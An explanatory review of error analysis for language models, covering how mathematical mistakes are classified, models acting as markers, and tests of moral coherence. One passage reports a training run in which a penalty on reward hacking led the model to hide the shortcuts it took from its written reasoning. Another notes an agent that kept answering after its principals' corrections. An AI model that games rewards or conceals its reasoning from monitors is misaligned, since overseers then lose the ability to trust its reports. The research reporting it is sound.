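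The annotators also had to choose a type of error, but about three-quarters of their choices fell into two categories, so Yeadon and colleagues dropped error types from the main study. Even then, the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions that had a right answer but a false step, so this group depends heavily on one person's judgement.

Shi and colleagues report much better agreement, with a κ of 0.796, but they kept only 1,997 of the 10,000 flawed pieces of reasoning they started with. The discarded pieces included any whose error could plausibly belong to more than one category. High agreement on the rest shows that people can apply the categories to clear cases, but many real mistakes are ambiguous.

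The error in step 2 of the coat argument, for example, fits three of the four categories in *MMErroR*. The model may have misapplied the concept of a percentage (knowledge), combined proportions wrongly (reasoning), or overlooked the words "the new price" (understanding the question). Shi and colleagues would probably have excluded it.

Even an overall verdict on a proof can be hard to agree on. In *GTBench* (2026), by Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, agreement between pairs of human markers ranged from κ = 0.48 to 0.83 on graduate-level proofs about graphs (networks of points and lines). In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), experts marking from 0 to 7 reached 0.76 on a version of κ that gives partial credit for close marks. None of the models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with one another.

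### Models as markers

Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a model classify the mistakes. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) used one to assign failed proofs to ten named categories, such as circular reasoning, or to "Others". People checked only whether each proof should pass, which can't show whether the model chose the right category for a proof that failed.

Petrov and colleagues found that models could be very generous markers. The experts gave the model QwQ's answers an average of 1.2 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave them 23.8. Another marker, o4-mini, was closer to the experts but favoured models from its own developer, OpenAI.

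Newer models still accept many invalid proofs. Kong and colleagues gave models 888 proofs that experts had checked. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96 per cent of the valid proofs but rejected only 38 per cent of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73 per cent of the invalid proofs, but it both rejected the proof and gave reasons that matched the experts' for only 55 per cent of all the invalid proofs. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete diagnosis. These proofs were harder to judge than most because Kong and colleagues selected ones on which a checking model's verdicts varied.

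Yeadon and colleagues found that giving the marker the correct answer helped in only some cases. They had eight models look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the answer. With it, the share of solutions with wrong final answers that the models caught rose by 30 percentage points, but they were no better at catching a false step in a solution that reached the right answer.

Yeadon and colleagues then told seven of the models that a wrong answer was correct. When this answer matched a flawed solution's conclusion, the models flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. When it contradicted a sound solution, they flagged the solution 58 points more often. In 83 per cent of the newly flagged cases, they placed the error at a step in the middle of the reasoning. An error analysis that relied on these labels would include errors that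 the solutions did not contain.

### Naming errors and answering questions

*MMErroR* tests whether models can name the error in someone else's reasoning. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, chose the right category 67 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for random guessing and 76 to 90 per cent for human experts.

Shi and colleagues then tested whether models are better at answering questions whose errors they can name. For each of five models, they took 200 questions whose error the model had named correctly and 200 whose error it had named incorrectly, then had the model answer the original questions. The table shows the percentage each model answered correctly.

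| Model | Error named correctly | Error named wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.0 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.5 | 74.5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 85.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.0 | 72.5 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the ability to find what went wrong is closely tied to understanding the problem. But, as with error consistency, a mix of easy and hard questions could produce the same result. One way to check would be to compare how other models do on the questions whose errors GPT-5.2 named correctly and on the rest. If they also do better on the first group, those questions are probably easier.

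A second experiment avoids this problem because it used the same 200 questions throughout. GPT-5.2 answered 80.5 per cent correctly when it saw the flawed reasoning, 82.0 per cent when Shi and colleagues also told it which step was wrong, and 89.5 per cent when they told it the type of error instead. Telling Llama 4 Maverick the type raised its score only from 74.0 to 76.5 per cent. For a strong model, a category can be useful advice because a label such as "misread the picture" implies a remedy, looking again, while a step number only locates the mistake.

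### Describing the text or the cause

The categories in *MMErroR* can describe only the text, even though they sound like causes. GPT-5 had the correct answers and wrote the flawed reasoning on request, so a passage labelled "visual perception error" reads as if someone had misread a chart, though nobody had. Knowledge errors make up 44 per cent of the benchmark, but that figure depends on which errors GPT-5 wrote and which passed the later filtering, so it doesn't show how often models make such errors on their own.

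*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses its categories of "cognitive error" more cautiously, to describe observable flaws in an AI system's behaviour and suggest hypotheses about what went wrong, which still need to be investigated. The categories don't imply that the system has a human-like mind.

Each hypothesis about the coat mistake predicts something different. If the model treats equal percentages as equal amounts, it should also answer that a town that grows by half and then shrinks by half returns to its original size. If it overlooked "the new price", it should answer correctly when the question says "20 per cent of the £120". If the mistake was a slip, it should often disappear when the question is repeated.

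An unsupported premise stated as fact needs the same kind of follow-up. Gemini 2.5 Flash based one of its proofs on a false statement about random fields in three dimensions, which it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". It may have learned something false about these fields, or it may have written the kind of sentence that often appears in such proofs. If it rejected the same statement when asked about it separately, it would have failed to use what it had learned when it wrote the proof.

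*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* comes closer to causes by representing people's wrong answers to abstract puzzles as short programs. It uses the programs to sort the errors into seven categories, plus one for those it can't classify. The most common error, at 45.2 per cent, is using the wrong feature to decide something, such as colouring shapes by position when the rule depends on size. In another category, people correctly apply only some of the steps, and the programs for these errors are much shorter than the full rule. The categories are more specific than "faulty logic", and researchers can test each program on new puzzles. But different programs can give the same wrong answer, just as different methods of carrying can when people add numbers.

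*Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, explores a typology of mistakes for any person, animal or machine in any subject. It argues that statistics such as error consistency can hide details of a solver's strategy that would help in choosing a remedy. But a category as general as "misunderstood the question" could cover a physics answer and a legal essay whose mistakes have little in common. A general category would be useful if it predicted which mistakes a solver would make in a new subject, or which kind of help would work there. The paper accepts that errors alone give only a partial picture of a solver.

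### Teaching people where models fail

A category can help people predict a model's failures even if it doesn't explain their cause. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues sorted questions by topic and looked for groups where a model got at least a third of the questions wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 38 per cent of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which contained 11 per cent of its errors, so there may be fewer simple warnings to teach people about better models.

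In another experiment, 20 people judged whether they should rely on GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions. They then studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting where it would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). The experiment had no comparison group that skipped the descriptions, so seeing the questions twice may have contributed to the improvement.

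The accuracy of people's predictions fell from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 per cent on machine learning. They seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that didn't clearly match them. Like the annotators who disagreed about error types, they had trouble deciding what belonged in a category.

### Mistakes that the written reasoning leaves out

When the text is the answer, as in a proof, a false step is an error regardless of its cause. Errors in the reasoning a model writes before answering are less reliable evidence, because that reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer.

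Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes how training can make this worse. Google examined a small training run that was not used for any released model. In that run, a penalty for "reward hacking", which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended, had affected the model's written reasoning.

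During the run, words associated with these shortcuts appeared 61 per cent less often in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts appeared 26 per cent more often in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run without the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, the number the model mentioned in its reasoning fell by about 10 per cent, so someone who classified mistakes from the reasoning alone would have thought the model was improving. Google noticed the increase because it also looked for shortcuts in the solutions. That is possible when a shortcut leaves traces in the finished work, but an essay may give no sign of how the model chose its conclusion.

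## Applying error analysis to moral reasoning

Many moral questions, unlike arithmetic problems, have no agreed answer. Suppose Daniel has epilepsy and has asked his doctor to keep it private. Daniel drives his brother Mark's children to school, and Mark asks the doctor what is wrong with Daniel. Thoughtful people disagree about whether the doctor should tell Mark, so a model could give either answer without making a mistake.

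Most researchers have used other people's verdicts as an answer key. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' moral competence. In 52 of them, researchers compared models' verdicts with a reference such as the judgements of crowd-workers or experts. Only ten papers included a check of whether a verdict fell within the range that reasonable people might accept.

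A majority view can also be inconsistent. Suppose Ann thinks the children are in danger and that this justifies telling Mark. Ben agrees about the danger but doesn't think it justifies breaking a confidence. Carla thinks danger would justify telling Mark but doubts the children are in any. Two of the three believe the children are in danger, and two believe danger would justify telling Mark, yet two would not tell him. A model that matched the majority on all three questions would contradict itself.

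Some faults don't depend on which verdict is right. A solver can miss a relevant fact, such as Daniel's driving, or respond to an irrelevant one, such as the day of the week. It can contradict itself or misapply its own principle, such as by saying that the patient's wishes settle the matter and then ignoring Daniel's wishes. People with very different moral views would recognise all four as faults, though they may disagree about which facts are relevant.

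Snoswell and colleagues would hold models to the standard that people in a diverse society apply to one another. A reasonable solver avoids clearly unacceptable verdicts, justifies its verdicts adequately and treats similar cases alike. When it errs, it makes "reasonable mistakes", which other people can anticipate and guard against.

### Scoring reasons instead of verdicts

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg faced the same problem when he studied children in the 1950s. He asked them about Heinz, a man who steals a drug he can't afford in order to save his dying wife. Kohlberg scored the children's reasons, not whether they approved of the theft. He sorted the reasons into six stages, from avoiding punishment, through respect for law, to universal principles. Two children could therefore give opposite verdicts and be at the same stage.

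Georg Lind built a test on these stages that measures moral competence separately from opinions. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* describes its two dilemmas, each followed by 12 statements. Six argue for the decision in the story and six against it, with one argument per stage on each side. People score high if they rate arguments by stage, regardless of which side the arguments support, and near zero if they rate every argument on their own side highly and every other argument poorly.

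Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected that his stages ranked reasoning about justice above reasoning about care, so a different moral outlook could look like immaturity. Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually reach a verdict through a quick emotional reaction and find reasons for it afterwards. If so, their reasons don't show how they reached the verdict. But reasons can have some effect on verdicts. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms.

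Haidt's objection is even more serious for language models, because their training text contains many moral arguments. A model could write a sophisticated defence of any verdict, even if the defence played no part in reaching that verdict. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in a February 2026 *Nature* paper. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) summarise the problem in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* by saying that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning while lacking stable commitments.

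UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at one author's university, describes the tests that Haas and colleagues want. The researchers distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them because of morally relevant considerations). Models may have memorised the standard dilemmas, so the tests need new questions, designed so that a model can't pass by guessing what the questioner wants to hear.

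One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother. Presumably, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child, which makes the son a genetic half-brother of the child he raises. Nobody has committed incest, though the case may sound like it, and a model that condemned it as incest would be reacting to the resemblance.

Haas and colleagues also want testers to vary both relevant and irrelevant facts. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but planning a surprise party usually makes it acceptable. The day of the week makes no difference. The same method can test a model's stated reasons. If a model says that the doctor should tell Mark because Daniel drives the children, a tester can remove that fact from the case and see whether the verdict changes. None of the papers Snoswell and colleagues surveyed had investigated whether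 models' justifications were the actual basis for their verdicts.

### Finding the relevant facts

Test writers usually do part of the moral reasoning themselves. A typical dilemma is a few sentences long, nearly all of them relevant, and uses words like "steal" or "betray" to show what is at stake. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper in which the model had to pick out the relevant details from a raw stream of information.

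In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested six models with and without this help. The models and members of the public answered five questions about each story. They listed the morally relevant features, divided 100 points of importance among them, explained why the features mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would need to know. Other people then compared pairs of replies and chose the better one on each question.

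The first experiment used 12 published stories. The second used 12 new ones that had less morally loaded language and mixed relevant facts with irrelevant details. The table shows the chance that a model's reply would beat the human reply at identifying relevant features, calculated from the strengths Kilov and colleagues report. A dash means they found no significant difference from people.

| Model | Published stories (%) | New stories (%) |
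|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | – |
| o1 | 56 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45 |

Claude and Gemini were also worse than people at weighing features in the new stories, but no model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching conclusions in either experiment. These models therefore struggled mainly with noticing and weighing the relevant facts. Most moral tests present those facts already picked out and weighed.

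The comparison has some weaknesses. The two experiments used different stories, so the hidden facts may not have caused the whole change. GPT-4o helped rewrite the new stories, which may have made them easier for GPT-4o. Kilov and colleagues also picked the best human reply to each story, so the models were competing with good answers rather than typical ones. Even the best replies from professional philosophers did no better than those from the public. Either training in ethics didn't help with these stories, or the judges couldn't tell when it did.

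MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that benchmarks reach different conclusions about moral competence because they define it differently. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) shows how much the task can matter. It is much more optimistic about models than the study by Kilov and colleagues, which Lazar had also worked on.

Zhu and Lazar re-examined MoReBench, which scores models' essays about dilemmas against lists of points written by philosophers. GPT-5.4's essays scored 68 per cent on a sample of 100 dilemmas. When they asked it to list marking criteria instead, it covered 88 per cent of the philosophers' points. An essay writer has to select, so leaving out a consideration doesn't show that the writer was unaware of it. Also, 44 per cent of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general, and rewriting them raised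 models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

The lists don't show that models reason well, though. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, almost as many as Claude Opus 4.6 at 89 per cent. But its essays scored only 54 per cent, against 71 per cent for Claude's. A long list of general considerations will cover most of the points whether or not its writer could apply them. Mistral may have named considerations it couldn't apply, like the models that could define a rhyme scheme but not complete a rhyme.

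### Details that should not affect the verdict

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, than people did. They also had a yes–no bias, so their verdicts depended on whether "yes" or "no" meant acting. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, people did not show the yes–no bias, and both biases persisted in models on more naturalistic dilemmas.

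Of these biases, the tendency to answer "no" however a question is worded is more clearly an error than the preference for inaction. Many people hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction could reflect a moral view. But no moral view justifies answering "no" to both "Do you approve of this action?" and "Do you oppose it?", unless the respondent is neutral or undecided.

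Even a clear contradiction can have several causes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them using 20 dilemmas and about 1.35 million answers from ten newer models. Let *p*₊ be the chance that a model endorses an action when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and *p*₋ the chance when "no" is. Then

- *z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 estimates the model's view of the action;
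- *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋ estimates the pull of the answer format.

A model that always says "no" has *p*₊ = 0 and *p*₋ = 1, which makes *b* −1 and *z* 0, so its answers can't be used to infer its view. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, came close to this, with a *b* of −0.91 when "yes" was printed first. Huang reversed the printed order to divide this into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for its position. Sonnet 4.5 did have a view that the yes–no questions could not measure, since its ratings of the same actions on numerical scales were fairly consistent and close to the average for all the models.

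Some models had the opposite problem. GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning turned off, had a *b* of only −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary check. But when the answers were labelled A and B, Huang found a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whichever letter meant "yes". Other labels gave similar results. When the labels were "yes" and "no", a pull away from the word "yes" may have cancelled out the pull towards affirming.

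One test avoided answer labels by asking the model for a decision in ordinary prose, which another model then classified. These decisions correlated well with the ratings, typically at 0.87. So a model that contradicts itself on yes–no questions may have a fairly stable moral view but a fault in how it answers.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that irrelevant emotional text or pictures could shift models' moral judgements by over 30 per cent. Negative text or pictures were especially likely to lead to immoral choices.

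It is harder to say when a model responds too strongly to a relevant fact. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform. Spelling out the consequences moved people's preferences moderately but completely reversed some models' preferences. The paper calls such models "hyper-utilitarian", but comparing them with a group's average may mislead. If 30 people out of 100 completely change their minds, the group's preference moves by only 30 points. A model could resemble one of those 30 people, so it would be better to compare its shift with how far each person moved.

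### Testing coherence without an answer key

Libert and colleagues propose four conditions that they think any coherent moral policy should meet, whatever its values. They tested nine models against these conditions, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with each model acting as an AI agent in three situations. In one, a chemical plant is leaking and an engineer asks the agent to intervene, but the agent's instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, the agent may recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer asks a financial company's agent about its data policy, and the agent has been instructed to prefer giving a link over answering directly.

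The researchers wrote each situation in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness. The leak, for example, ranged from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a school. Each model answered each of the 25 combinations 100 times. Let *p* be the share of answers that choose a given action at one level, averaged over the wordings. The measures below leave out corrections for random noise.

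| Condition | Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Rewording the same facts doesn't change the verdict | *S* = 1 − √(variance between wordings ÷ largest possible variance) |
| Monotonicity | Verdicts don't move back and forth as the stakes rise | *M* = net change in *p* ÷ total movement in *p* |
| Decisiveness | Verdicts aren't close to a coin toss | *D* = 1 − 4 × average of *p*(1 − *p*) |
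| Pareto viability | The agent takes an option that everyone affected prefers and the authorities permit | *P* = 2 × (share of correct choices) − 1 |

If *p* goes from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 as the stakes rise, the net change is 0.6 and the total movement is 1.0, so *M* is 0.6. For *P*, the researchers wrote extra versions in which new information settles the dilemma, such as the manager approving the intervention or the intervention turning out to be unnecessary. The overall score is the fourth root of *S* × *M* × *D* × *P*, so failing completely on any one condition makes it zero.

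No model met all four conditions in all three situations, and average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. In the worst case, rewording one situation at one level moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts by 99 percentage points. Good results in one situation often didn't carry over to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policy.

Claude responded sensibly to price, recommending the more expensive plan 96 per cent of the time when it cost little more and 2 per cent of the time when it would have taken half the customer's pension. On the data policy, Claude almost always answered directly while Kimi K2.6 usually held back, and both scored about 0.8, so models with different values could score about equally well. Claude lost marks because it sometimes insisted on answering even after the company's lawyers had found errors in its information and the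 customer had asked to read the policy online.

Libert and colleagues intended *S* and *D* to measure separate faults, but the two overlap. Suppose a model always acts under three of the wordings and never acts under the other two. Its choice never varies within a wording, and *S* is close to zero, but *p* is 0.6, so *D* is only 0.04. A model that chooses by coin toss under every wording gets a *D* of 0 and an *S* of 1. Low decisiveness could therefore come from sensitivity to wording or from random choice, and a tester needs *S* to tell which. Random choice may reflect indifference between two acceptable options.

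Libert and colleagues suggest that the concept of "alignment", meaning the fit between a system's behaviour and human values, may not meaningfully apply to present agents. Three situations are a small basis for such a broad claim. They also accept that their results could be explained either by a coherent policy that wording disturbs or by the lack of any such policy. Huang's results support the first explanation for at least some dilemmas, since changing the answer format revealed more consistent views.

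### One case in eight versions

Daniel's case could test whether a solver's answers are coherent and which facts it responds to. In every version, Daniel's seizures are not under control, Mark asks the doctor what is wrong, and the solver decides whether the doctor should tell Mark.

One hypothetical solver tracks the relevant considerations: Daniel's wishes, any danger to other people and Daniel's own safety. A second follows a crude rule, "never tell without the patient's permission". A third imitates familiar text by giving the verdict that usually goes with the most striking phrase in the story. It answers "tell" when the story mentions children in a car or an emergency, or states outright that the patient gives permission. Otherwise it answers "keep private", the usual advice about medical secrets.

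| Version | Tracks considerations | Crude rule | Imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Daniel gives permission and doesn't drive | Tell | Tell | Tell |
| 2. Daniel refuses and doesn't drive | Keep private | Keep private | Keep private |
| 3. Daniel refuses and drives Mark's children to school | Disputed | Keep private | Tell |
| 4. Daniel refuses; he used to drive the children but has sold his car | Keep private | Keep private | Tell |
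| 5. Daniel can't face the conversation and asks the doctor to have it for him; he doesn't drive | Tell | Tell | Keep private |
| 6. Daniel is unconscious after a seizure, has never said what he wants, and Mark needs to know how to keep him safe | Tell | Keep private | Tell |
| 7. Version 2, with the brothers renamed Diego and Mateo | Keep private | Keep private | May change |
| 8. Version 2, asking whether the doctor should keep the condition from Mark | Keep private | Keep private | May change |

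All three solvers give the same answers to versions 1 and 2, so they would all get full marks on a test made only of familiar cases like these. Versions 4 and 5 expose the imitator because the familiar phrases no longer match the facts. In version 4 the words about driving children remain but the danger is gone, and in version 5 Daniel gives permission without using the word. Version 6 exposes the crude rule, because even people who take medical privacy very seriously would usually let the doctor tell Mark what he needs to know, since Daniel can't be asked and would probably want the help.

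Version 3 has no expected answer because some people would tell Mark, while others would keep the confidence and report Daniel to the licensing authority. But adding the danger should not make telling Mark less acceptable, so a solver that tells him in version 2 but not in version 3 has made an error on almost any view. It would also help to ask the solver to rate the strength of the case for telling Mark from 0 to 10. Someone who puts privacy first but takes the danger seriously would probably give a higher rating in version 3 than in version 2, while the crude rule gives no reason to change it.

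Each version would need several wordings and repeated runs. The tester should also use less familiar facts, because driving with epilepsy is a standard example in medical ethics. For example, Daniel might have fainting fits and hold the safety rope when Mark goes climbing. A solver that tracks the considerations should treat this case like the driving case.

### Inferring considerations from verdicts

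Psychologists already infer people's moral considerations from patterns in their verdicts. In the trolley problem, someone who would push a man off a bridge to save five others may care a great deal about saving lives or very little about killing. Someone who refuses to push may object to killing or simply prefer to do nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews a method called the CNI model that separates these possibilities.

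The method uses four versions of each dilemma. In two versions of one dilemma, a student has caught a contagious virus, and the only medicine that would stop it spreading would kill her. In the other two, she will die unless the hospital sends her home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other. Norms forbid acting in the first pair and require it in the second, and acting does more good than harm in one version of each pair.

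The model assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability *C*. Otherwise, the person follows the norm with probability *N*. If neither consequences nor the norm decides the matter, the person does nothing with probability *I*. Write *A* for (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*), the chance of acting for neither reason. The chance of acting in each version is then:

| | Benefits exceed costs | Costs exceed benefits |
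|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting | *C* + *A* | *A* |
| Norm requires acting | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + *A* | (1 − *C*)*N* + *A* |

Suppose people act 44 and 14 per cent of the time in the top row, and 79 and 49 per cent in the bottom row. The difference across each row is 30 points, so *C* is 0.3. The difference down each column is 35 points, so *N* is 0.35/0.7, or 0.5, and *I* is 0.6. The model requires consequences to make the same difference in both rows, so it may not fit the data.

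When people retook the test a month later, their *C* and *N* scores correlated with their earlier scores at 0.81 and 0.84, but their *I* scores correlated at only 0.41. The preference for inaction (*I*) is therefore a less reliable measure of an individual than *C* or *N*.

*Consequences, norms, and inaction* objects that some people may interpret the dilemmas differently from the experimenters. The usual check requires only that most people agree with the experimenters' classification, but a minority who disagree could still change the results. Someone who doubts that the medicine would stop the virus, for instance, may refuse to give it because of the consequences, and the model would count the refusal as following the norm.

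*What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?* (Wu and Deng, 2025) reports that norms influenced the verdicts of three open models more than consequences did. But a verdict that follows a norm could come from tracking the norm or from repeating the usual advice, and the paper's CNI model has no separate term for imitation.

A Q-matrix could show which skills each moral reasoning question requires. Its columns would be considerations such as consent, danger and a patient's own safety, along with the ability to ignore names, wording and misleading phrases. No published study appears to have fitted such a table to moral reasoning in people or models.

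DINA, the basic model for use with a Q-matrix, needs answers that can be scored as right or wrong, which is difficult when moral verdicts are disputed. A tester could avoid disputed verdicts by making each row a pair of versions and scoring whether the verdict changes or stays the same between them, where nearly everyone agrees on which it should do. Versions 1 and 2 would require the solver to consider only consent, since the verdict should change with Daniel's permission. Versions 2 and 4 would require the solver to see that mentioning a past danger doesn't create a present one. As with skills, each consideration would also need a pair that depends on it alone.

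DINA would still handle conflicts badly. In version 3, a solver may notice both the refusal and the danger and reasonably give either verdict. DINA cannot represent how much weight the solver gives to each. Ratings would suit such cases better than answers marked right or wrong.

Tamboli and colleagues identify the main barrier to using these methods widely in education as building the Q-matrix, not fitting the model. Building one for moral cases would probably be harder, because annotators who disagree about ethics may also disagree about what a case requires. Agreement among people with different moral views would be better evidence for the Q-matrix than a simple majority.

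### Different values, bad values and human failings

Someone who accepts that many moral views are reasonable could object that a supposed error may only reflect a different ethic. Even the names in version 7 might be relevant. Families in some cultures routinely share medical information, so a model might treat a name as evidence of what the patient would want. That would be stereotyping, but not a random response to spelling. The objection is weaker when the story includes the patient's wishes, as version 2 does, because the name then adds nothing useful. Changing the verdict because of the name would then be hard to defend on any moral view.

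A model can also be perfectly consistent and have terrible values. Llama 3.3 scored a perfect 1.00 on the chemical leak case. Libert and colleagues explain that several models did what the engineer asked in this case, however serious the leak was, unless new information settled the matter. That may have been a good policy here, but a model could get a perfect score without giving any weight to how much harm the leak would do.

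Libert and colleagues accept this and describe their conditions as a minimum, not a target. They also warn that training models to score well could encourage rigid rules. A tester can catch a consistently bad model by adding cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether a doctor may sell Daniel's records to a blackmailer.

People fail some of these tests too. They often prefer inaction, and they sometimes judge an argument by whether they like its conclusion. But the people in the study by Cheung and colleagues didn't show the models' yes–no bias. Libert and colleagues didn't test people, so nobody knows how much their five wordings would affect human answers. Researchers could test this by giving each wording to a different group of a few hundred people, so that nobody could remember an earlier answer. If the groups' answers differed only slightly, that would suggest that the large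 swings are a fault specific to models. Large differences would suggest that the wordings had changed something that mattered.
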